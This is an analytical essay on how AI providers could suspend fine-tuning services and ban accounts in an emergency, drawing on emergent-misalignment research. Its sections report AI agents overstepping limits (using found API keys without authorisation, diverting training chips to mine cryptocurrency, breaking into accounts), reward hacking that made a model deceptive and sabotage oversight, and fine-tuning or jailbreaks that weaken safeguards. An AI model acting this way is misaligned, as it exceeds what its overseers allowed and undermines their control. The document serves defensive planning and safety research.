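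A customer can also copy some of a closed model's behaviour without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and OpenAI's guide recommends it for teaching a smaller OpenAI model to do a larger one's tasks. The copy would probably be worse than the original, and the customer would need to collect the answers before the provider closed the service. The risk of copying is still a reason to suspend a dangerous tuned model while people decide what to do.

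### An order for closing the service

The public documentation describes the controls that customers have over their own jobs. To close a whole service, the provider needs internal versions that work on every account at once, and it should have tried them out before an emergency. A reasonable order would be:

1. Call every company that resells the model or its fine-tuning. This should start first because it depends on other people and may take the longest. The call has worked when somebody with the authority to close the service has confirmed that they are doing so.

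2. Refuse new uploads and new jobs, including jobs that start from an already tuned model, and stop customers from resuming paused ones. A test account should get a refusal, and the job list should show nothing created after the cut-off. The test account must belong to an organisation that could tune models the day before. OpenAI already turns newcomers away, so a refusal to a new account would prove nothing.

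3. Block requests to tuned models and their checkpoints, apart from any that staff have tested and exempted, such as the hospital's. The names of OpenAI's tuned models begin with "ft:", which makes them fairly easy to pick out. On Azure customers choose the name of each deployment, so staff have to look up which model is behind it. The block has worked when test requests return errors and traffic to all but the exempted models falls to zero.

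4. Cancel queued and running jobs, and turn off automatic deployment. Each job should show as cancelled, with no name for a finished model. Staff should check the list again an hour or so later, because some jobs will have finished just as the order went out.

5. Freeze the stored models so that nobody can deploy, copy or share them. The sign of success is that an attempt to deploy a stored model fails, both in its original region and in another one. Freezing is better than deleting at this point, since investigators may need the models and the training files.

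6. Compare the list of blocked models with the record of successful jobs. Every successful job should lead to a blocked final model and its blocked checkpoints, to an approved exemption, or to a record that the customer had deleted the model. Anything left over may still be running.

7. Look for the remaining endpoints, the addresses to which software can send requests, and repeat the tests at each.

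For the tests in step 3, sending a real request is more reliable than checking a status label. Microsoft's documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that existing customers can still use, but in the Azure API the status "Deprecated" means the model has been retired and no longer accepts requests. A tired engineer could easily confuse the two. The status can also lag behind the retirement date. A request to a retired base model on Azure returns the error "410 Gone", which is much harder to misread.

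The endpoints in step 7 are easy to miss because several of them exist to keep a customer's service going when something closes:

- A second region. Microsoft advises customers to deploy tuned models in at least two regions so that traffic can move if one fails, and to send regular requests so that the models don't become dormant. If the provider closes only one region, the customer's software may switch to the other by itself.
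- Another account or project. Azure customers can deploy a tuned model under a different subscription, or in a different organisation's account if they have permission in both. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* describes how an organisation's owner can share a tuned model with its other projects.
- Dedicated capacity. OpenAI may let some customers keep using a model on capacity reserved for them after it has shut the model down on the standard API.
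- A cloud company that provides the tuning for the developer. Tessl, a software company, notes that customers can tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic would need Amazon to carry out most of these steps.
- A platform with its own fine-tuning API. Core42, a cloud company, documents separate calls for managing jobs and uses a GPT-4o model in its example. Whether a block at OpenAI or Microsoft would stop such a job depends on whose computers do the training.

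The provider can best test the closure by keeping a harmless tuned model in each of these places before any emergency, then sending each one a request once the closure should be complete. If any of them responds, the closure is incomplete.

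## What suspending closed fine-tuning would stop in an emergency

Blocking every endpoint is a lot of work, and whether it is worth doing depends on the emergency. Suppose a provider has managed it, so that customers can neither start new fine-tuning jobs nor use the models they have already tuned. Four kinds of emergency might seem to call for this:

1. A customer deliberately weakens a model's safeguards.
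2. A customer trains a model on harmless-looking examples, and it starts behaving badly in general.
3. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, gets hold of an account and orders training jobs.
4. The developer's own training goes wrong.

A suspension stops customers from fine-tuning, whatever their intentions. It would probably also stop an AI using a customer's account, but it does not stop the developer's own training.

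### Customers who weaken safeguards on purpose

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the provider's checks don't catch every case. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that incorrect but innocent-looking training data may get past safeguards meant to flag malicious data. Tests on finished models cover only the kinds of harm the provider thought to test for.

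The main advantage of a suspension is that the provider doesn't have to work out which customers mean harm. When staff discover one dangerous model that passed every check, they don't know how many others did too. Blocking all the tuned models also blocks the dangerous ones they haven't found. In the water-plant incident, the suspension stopped 80 of the 100 dangerous answers a day.

The suspension wouldn't delete answers that customers have already saved. It would also do little to stop someone who just wants a model that refuses less, because they can download one.

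### Harmless-looking training that makes a model misbehave

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment.

In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and then asked it about unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the tuned model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. Versions trained on secure code did not show the effect.

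The often-quoted figure of 20 per cent for the model's misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is a better guide to how often the model gives misaligned answers. That rate would still be alarming in a product that answers thousands of questions a day.

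Wang and colleagues found that incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects had the same effect as flawed code. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that somebody who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by screening. But causing misalignment took a lot of bad data. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, or when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong.

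#### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using over a million answers in total. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs were very large, with more than 200 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

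A model's susceptibility to emergent misalignment probably depends on more than its size. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites other research that produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. The studies used different training set-ups and tests, so a provider can't assume that a small model is safe. But if larger models are more susceptible, providers of the most powerful closed models have the most reason to worry.

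#### What causes it

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning it on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate a character who would give them. Such a character also behaves badly in other ways, so the bad behavior spreads well beyond the subject of the fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects behaviour.

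Later work mostly supports the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so it is more likely to be a cause than a by-product. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. But text on these themes was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of AI models, also seemed to matter.

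#### Whether a suspension is the right remedy

A suspension should work well on these customers, because they aren't trying to evade it. A company that wants a model to summarise its contracts has no special reason to switch quickly to another service, and may be grateful to hear that its model has a problem.

But the provider has less disruptive options. In the open-weight models, Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the improvement on the task. They couldn't stop GPT-4o early, because OpenAI didn't give them access to its intermediate versions, but training it in much smaller steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance. A provider controls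 both settings and could change them for every customer.

Kaczér and colleagues compared five kinds of defence that a provider could apply during training. The best was to mix in good examples, chosen because an aligned model gave them a much higher probability than a misaligned one did. None of the methods was perfect. Some made the model worse at learning legitimate tasks, and others made its answers less coherent. The experiments used fairly small open-weight models, so a provider would have to test the methods again on its own models.

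Models that are already misaligned may be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of the misalignment. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though the advice was unrelated to code. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

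A short suspension is therefore reasonable while the provider tests its customers' models and changes its training settings. Keeping the service closed for months would be hard to justify on these grounds alone. The toxic-persona feature might help staff decide which models to check first. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, when ordinary tests still showed nothing wrong.

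### A misaligned AI that orders training jobs

An AI agent that can use a company's API account can usually do anything a human employee with the same permissions can. If it had harmful aims, it might start fine-tuning jobs to produce a helper model that refuses fewer requests, or to change how a later version of the company's product behaves.

The evidence that this could happen is indirect, but agents can do the training. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 runs in which agents tuned small models. The agents reliably completed the whole process, from preparing the data to submitting a finished model, and improved on the original model in every benchmark.

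Agents also sometimes use access nobody gave them. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), each agent had ten hours and one high-end AI chip to improve a small model. Some found API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach an account, and used them without authorisation to generate training data. This unauthorised use of an account to train a model is the closest of these results to the scenario. But the agents were trying to do well at an assigned task, and there is no sign that they had a plan of their own.

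*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that, in tests, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of assigned tasks.

Something similar has happened outside a benchmark. According to a Reuters report relayed by TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July compromised accounts on four services and launched the wider attack from a test environment hosted by Modal, which rents out computing power. An agent that can take over accounts could presumably take over one with fine-tuning rights.

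None of these sources describes a misaligned AI ordering jobs through a commercial fine-tuning service for its own purposes. Such a case could easily stay out of public view. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that draws partly on developers' publications, notes that the public material on an incident often contains very little information. A job ordered by an AI would also look much like any other job, especially now that many customers legitimately use agents for this work.

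A suspension would help because it doesn't depend on the provider noticing the difference. It would be most effective against an AI that wanted to retrain a closed model, including a copy of itself, because the AI would need either the provider's service or stolen weights. Providers don't offer fine-tuning for every model they sell, so an AI often couldn't retrain itself this way even without a suspension. An AI that only wanted a capable helper could rent computing power and tune an open-weight model, as the agents in the benchmarks did. To prevent that, somebody would have to cut off its accounts and money.

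### Training inside the developer's own systems

The fine-tuning service is a product for customers. The developer's researchers train models on internal systems, usually before any customer has access to the result, so closing the service has no effect on an internal training run.

The evidence is better for this kind of emergency than for an AI ordering its own training jobs. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards. It was testing the models rather than training them, but suspending customer fine-tuning would have been just as useless.

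Allens (2026), an Australian law firm, describes a case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba that happened during training. An experimental agent called ROME diverted some of the chips allocated to its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to. The training rewarded it for completing tasks, and more computing power apparently helped it do that.

Faulty rewards can also change a model's behaviour in less visible ways. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong answers, it became misaligned on unrelated questions. In a separate experiment, rewarding a model for cheating on real coding problems made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although it still passed the main misalignment test. A developer could reward cheating without noticing, because a model that cheats successfully looks like one that is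 doing well.

The response to such an emergency is to stop the training run, cut its network connections and revoke its credentials. That usually takes an order from someone with authority over research, who may not be the person in charge of customer products. An emergency plan that includes "freeze fine-tuning" should therefore specify whether the freeze covers the company's own training jobs.

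### Where customers would go instead

How much a suspension achieves against deliberate misuse depends mainly on how good the alternatives are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects several estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones:

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
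| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The general gap has stayed fairly small, but it varies by subject. The cyber figure, which is the most relevant to a water-plant attack, suggests that a suspension could keep an advanced ability from spreading widely for about half a year.

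These estimates compare the best closed models with the best open ones. Customers can't fine-tune many of the best closed models, so the relevant gap is between open-weight models and the closed models that customers can tune. That gap may be much smaller, or open-weight models may even be ahead.

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest closed models in the spring of 2026, scored 158, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 152. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI still lets its remaining customers tune, scored only 138. Somebody who lost access to GPT-4.1 tuning and moved to Kimi would have a much better model.

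Suspending Google's fine-tuning service might block access to something that people couldn't easily get elsewhere, while suspending OpenAI's probably wouldn't. Google's customers can tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), an item on a news aggregator. That model scored 156 on Epoch AI's index, slightly ahead of Kimi, although the margins of error overlap.

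A general score leaves out practical obstacles. Kimi K2.6 is far too large for a home computer, and tuning it takes expensive hardware and more skill than uploading a file to OpenAI. Some people would give up or settle for a smaller model. But Epoch AI estimates that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year, so this obstacle doesn't last long.

#### Models that already refuse less

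People who want a model with weaker safeguards may be able to use one that somebody else has already tuned. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories (model pages) on Hugging Face whose names or descriptions suggested that somebody had reduced a model's safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models made for other purposes.

The same study tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0 per cent on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. Some smaller ones complied as often as models five times their size. These rates do not measure the quality of the answers, and a weak model that complies with a request for help with a difficult attack may still fail to provide useful help.

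10a Labs (2026) made a newer, stricter count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, using an AI classifier to sort the search results and remove false positives. It found 3,471 original modified models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a tool automated much of the work in late 2025.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended these models, and classified 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. For instance, a security team might want a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks, as Hugging Face's responders did in July.

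Suspending fine-tuning at a closed provider is a minor inconvenience for someone who only wants a model that refuses less. It matters more to people who need a particular closed model's abilities, or who want to train a model on their own specialised material and don't know how to do it themselves.

### A worked example with 1,000 harmful attempts

As an invented example, suppose people make 1,000 attempts to tune a model for harmful purposes, 700 using open-weight models and 300 using closed services. The closed providers all suspend fine-tuning. People then move 180 of the 300 attempts to open-weight models and abandon the other 120.

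The suspension has prevented 12 per cent of all attempts and moved another 18 per cent to open-weight models, which are weaker if the closed models were ahead. The other 70 per cent are unaffected.

Attempts aren't all equally dangerous, so the number of attempts doesn't measure total harm. To account for the capability gap, suppose an attempt with a closed model causes 1 unit of harm on average, and an attempt with an open-weight model causes *r* units. Before the suspension, total harm is 300 + 700*r*. Afterwards, all 880 attempts use open-weight models, so total harm is 880*r*.

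| Harm per attempt with an open-weight model (*r*) | Total harm before | Total harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open-weight models are no use for this) | 300 | 0 | −100% |
| 0.2 | 440 | 176 | −60% |
| 0.5 | 650 | 440 | −32% |
| 1 (no gap) | 1,000 | 880 | −12% |
| 2 (open-weight models are better) | 1,700 | 1,760 | +4% |

The same suspension can eliminate the harm or slightly increase it, depending on *r*. It breaks even when *r* is about 1.7. Above that, the 180 people who moved to a better tool add more harm than was prevented when the other 120 gave up. This could happen if a provider suspended tuning for an old model like GPT-4.1 and its customers discovered how much open-weight models had improved.

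Nobody can work out *r* from a benchmark score. A lead of a few points might make no difference to somebody writing spam, but it could determine whether instructions for attacking a water plant work. In a real emergency, staff can estimate *r* by trying the dangerous task itself on the best open-weight models available that week. In the water-plant incident, *r* was close to zero, so the case for acting was strong.

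The example also keeps the number of people who move fixed at 180. More of them would probably give up if the gap were larger, since the substitute would be less useful. If only 90 moved when *r* was 0.5, the reduction would be 39 per cent instead of 32. But the most determined people are the least likely to give up, and they may also be the most dangerous.

### Whether it is worth doing

The best argument for a suspension is that it protects the most capable models customers can tune while nobody yet understands how people are misusing them. The provider can close its fine-tuning service without first identifying the culprits, and most customers can keep using the ordinary model. Even if open-weight models catch up in six months, a water company may need only a few weeks to fix its control systems.

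The provider should use the time a suspension gives it to improve its tests and warn the people at risk, and it should set a date for deciding whether to reopen. Otherwise the same problem will return when the service reopens, or through an open-weight model a few months later.

The best argument against suspension is that nearly everyone it stops is doing something harmless. Google Cloud lists classification, summarisation, answering questions from a text and chat among the tasks that tuning can improve. Suppose the 300 harmful attempts in the invented example were among 300,000 jobs. The provider would delay about 2,500 ordinary jobs for every harmful attempt that people abandoned. A week's delay is tolerable for most of those jobs. Suspension is worse for customers who lose a model they already rely on, some of whom will have spent a lot to make it. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding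 down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer facing the retirement of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on tuning it had been wasted.

A suspension also blocks some of the work that would help end the emergency. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model by fine-tuning it again, which a customer can't do while the service is closed. Outside researchers need the service too. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so Schreiber and Goldstein could study emergent misalignment in it only by tuning it through OpenAI. If the service had been closed, outsiders might have taken longer to discover the problem.

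The provider also can no longer monitor people who leave its service. While they use it, the provider has their training files and a record of their requests, and can ban them or report them to the police. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, points out that developers can't monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A provider that has already identified a few suspicious customers might learn more by quietly watching them for a day, as long as it can block dangerous answers during that time.

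## Banning accounts and whole classes of customers

A provider can also keep the model and its fine-tuning service running but ban particular customers, either for misuse or for belonging to a group, such as companies based in a certain country. A group ban requires evidence only of who belongs to the group, not of misuse, so it can work before anybody understands the misuse. But most of the customers it shuts out will probably have done nothing wrong.

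| Reason for the ban | What the provider has to know | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | What the account asked for, and which other accounts behave like it | Blocking a security researcher whose work looks like an attack |
| Country | Where the user is, from internet addresses, payment details or identity documents | Missing a user who connects through another country |
| Ownership | Who controls the company, from corporate records | Missing a subsidiary several layers down |
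| Business relation | Who the customer is and which companies it is tied to | Cutting off the customer's own users without warning |

### Finding the accounts

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service.

Misuse can be hard to recognise because a single request often looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which many ordinary customers might also write. But when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, somebody is probably collecting the answers to train a rival model. The provider then looks for links between the accounts, such as internet addresses,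 payment methods and the timing of requests. The accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent their traffic in a coordinated pattern.

Sometimes the harm doesn't appear in the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments.

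Other companies may see the part of an operation that the provider can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces the discovery of a scam network in Cambodia to a lead from WhatsApp. AI developers also share some information about misuse, but they worry about competition law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic has asked the US government to clarify how much developers may share.

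Sharing matters because a customer banned by one provider can still use the others' models. The dating studio used models from other developers to suggest replies and make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that groups may use different models at different stages of an operation. In an emergency, a provider that finds a malicious customer should therefore warn its competitors the same day.

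### When the detector is wrong

In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector is very good, catching 99 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the others.

The detector finds 99 of the 100 malicious accounts. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is about 1,000. If the provider bans every flagged account, about ten out of every eleven banned accounts will be innocent, because malicious accounts are so rare. Halving the rate of false alarms would still leave about 500 wrong bans.

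The usual remedy is to have people check the flagged accounts. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 1,099 accounts takes about 275 hours, so 20 reviewers could finish in 14 hours. In an emergency, the provider could suspend all the accounts first and restore each one when a reviewer clears it. That makes sense if, in those hours, a malicious account would do more than about ten times the harm that a suspension does to an innocent customer.

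Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, compared with 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of the bans on appeal, or about 0.4 per cent. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because only 3.5 per cent of the bans led to an appeal and some wrongly banned users probably didn't appeal. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but the share of mistakes among all bans may be well below that, because people who open fraudulent accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal.

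A mistaken ban can also cut off a company's whole staff if they all work through one account. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Anthropic had banned corporate accounts without warning.

### Stolen accounts

Banning an account is often the wrong response when a criminal is using a customer's account. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected login credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group then altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

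Microsoft could cancel a stolen credential, but the group could keep looking for others. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. When the case became public in January, members started blaming each other, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to incriminate the rest. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

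The lawsuit disrupted the group's business in a way that bans alone might not have. But it depended on a court order and a website the order could reach, and Microsoft itself says that "no disruption is complete in one day". A provider facing an attack on a water plant would have to cancel the credentials before suing.

Stolen credentials are still common. Anthropic found one political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, with the hacker's requests mixed in among those of the keys' owners. In another case, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

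The best response is usually to cancel the stolen key, tell the customer and help them issue a new one. This can fail if the thief has put malware on the customer's computer. Anthropic describes one scheme in which the malware kept collecting new login sessions after the victim had reset the old ones. In cases like this, the provider may need to keep the account suspended until the customer has removed the malware.

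### Bans by country

In June 2024, OpenAI began to tighten enforcement of its list of supported countries. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported on 25 June that developers in China had received memos about the coming block. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives 9 July as the starting date and lists China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among the affected countries, so developers had about two weeks' notice. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), used the time to invite those developers to switch.

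The block applied to traffic, so it could affect a developer in a supported country whose product had users in China. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning and tried to comply by blocking unsupported regions, but who had several API keys for different projects and couldn't tell which one had caused the problem. A provider that wants customers to help enforce a ban should tell them which key triggered the warning.

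Location is also fairly easy to disguise. A VPN (virtual private network), for instance, can make a connection appear to come from another country. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China and used VPNs. One posed as ordinary Americans angry about data centres and electricity prices. OpenAI banned both groups for running covert influence operations, two years after it tightened the country block. The block may have kept out many casual users, but OpenAI still had to monitor conduct to find these two groups.

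### Bans by ownership

A ban on customers in China doesn't cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Anthropic closed this gap on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which bars companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. That includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The announcement gave existing customers no transition period.

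Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer. It also worried that such companies would use Claude to develop competing models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Working out who owns a company can be complicated. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 80 per cent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a start-up in Ireland. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 48 per cent of the start-up, just under the limit. But the Beijing company controls the Singapore firm, which controls the start-up, so Anthropic's broader test of control would probably exclude the start-up. Staff would need all three companies' records to see this, and would struggle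 to collect such records for thousands of customers in one night.

Providers cannot use corporate records to identify excluded companies when employees buy access as private individuals. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries' accounts with Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic replied that it was the only leading AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad, and that it worked with its partners to find and ban violators. A ban based on ownership therefore has to cover resellers, who need the same list of excluded companies.

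Rules on location and ownership also give a provider a reason to ban customers whose conduct is ambiguous. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, which could lead to either medicines or weapons. Its automatic filter let most of the work through because it blocks help with known biological weapons and can't detect a researcher's intentions. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules.

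### Cutting off a business customer

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to its models for Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, though no misuse was involved. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

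This kind of ban needs no detector, since the provider knows who the customer is. It can also be very fast. Blumberg (2025), in *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*, reports that Windsurf's chief executive announced the cutoff on 3 June and complained of getting less than five days' notice.

The cut covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it didn't end their use in Windsurf. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), from Cognition, which later acquired Windsurf, reports that Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that ran the same models, but not enough for everyone. Windsurf removed direct access for people on free plans, who could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. It also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate. By 16 July, paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

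In an emergency, a provider could use the same contractual power to cut off a business that was passing dangerous requests to its model. The ban would have to cover resellers and the users' own accounts at the same time. The provider should also explain its reasons publicly, because customers who have seen a provider cut off a competitor's prospective subsidiary may suspect that this ban has a commercial motive too.

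### Banned users who come back

The best evidence on banned users returning comes from distillation, where Chinese labs have had strong reasons to regain access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. The labs bought access through proxy services, which relay customers' requests through large collections of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

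Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports Anthropic's accusation that operators linked to Alibaba ran a later, larger campaign, using almost 25,000 accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy person could easily reach. A limit on each account's use that was low enough to catch much of this would also have restricted many ordinary customers.

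By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That is about 1.6 million a day, compared with 640,000 in the period covered by the earlier accusation. Some of the difference may be because Anthropic had identified more of the accounts by then, not because the campaign grew. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses, but its accusations are detailed, and it attributes the campaigns to particular labs with high confidence.

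The effect of a ban depends on how long the user stays away and how quickly the provider finds the new account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banned user returns after one day. If the provider takes ten days to find each new account, the user is active for ten days out of every eleven, or 91 per cent of the time. Cutting detection to one day lowers that to 50 per cent. In general, the share of time the user is active is the detection time divided by the sum of the detection time and the time away.

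| Time to detect | Time to return | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 4% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 96% |

Slowing banned users' return by some factor helps as much as speeding up detection by the same factor. A provider might slow their return by checking new accounts more carefully or by blocking the payment method along with the account. If banned users can return within an hour, even detecting them within a day achieves very little.

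The calculation optimistically assumes that operators use one account at a time. Alibaba's operators had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Operators with a spare pool can return almost immediately. Banning their accounts one by one may then only show them which ones Anthropic has found, so it can be better to map the whole network and ban it at once. During an emergency, though, waiting to map the network may allow too much harm.

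Banned criminals and propagandists return too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had come back after an earlier ban. But bans are unusually hard to enforce against distillation, because a large company can pay for thousands of replacement accounts. Someone acting alone, with one bank card and little technical skill, may stay out much longer.

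### A broad ban in an emergency

The US government ordered an emergency ban on a whole class of users in 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Freifeld reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries could use the models.

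Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order, which was aimed at foreigners, took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Only identity checks made before the emergency could have prevented the ban from cutting off Americans.

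The ban probably did not remove much danger. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from OpenAI and Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. In the earlier example's terms, the substitutes were about as harmful as the original. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials may have worried about more than this one technique. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

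A broad ban is easiest to justify in the first hours, before the provider has a reliable detector. Suppose 90 of the 100 malicious accounts in the earlier example belong to a group of 10,000, such as accounts opened in the past week. Banning the group stops those 90 but also shuts out 9,910 innocent accounts. Running the detector on the group would catch about 89 malicious accounts and wrongly flag about 10 innocent ones, so a provider with a good detector has little reason to ban the whole group. Without one, shutting out 9,910 innocent accounts for a day may be worth it to protect a water supply, and the provider can use that day to build a detector.

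#### Error

Most people caught by a broad ban are innocent, even when the provider applies its rule perfectly. They also have no good way to clear themselves. Someone banned for the age of their account can only wait, because explaining what they were doing, as someone banned for conduct can, wouldn't address the reason for the ban.

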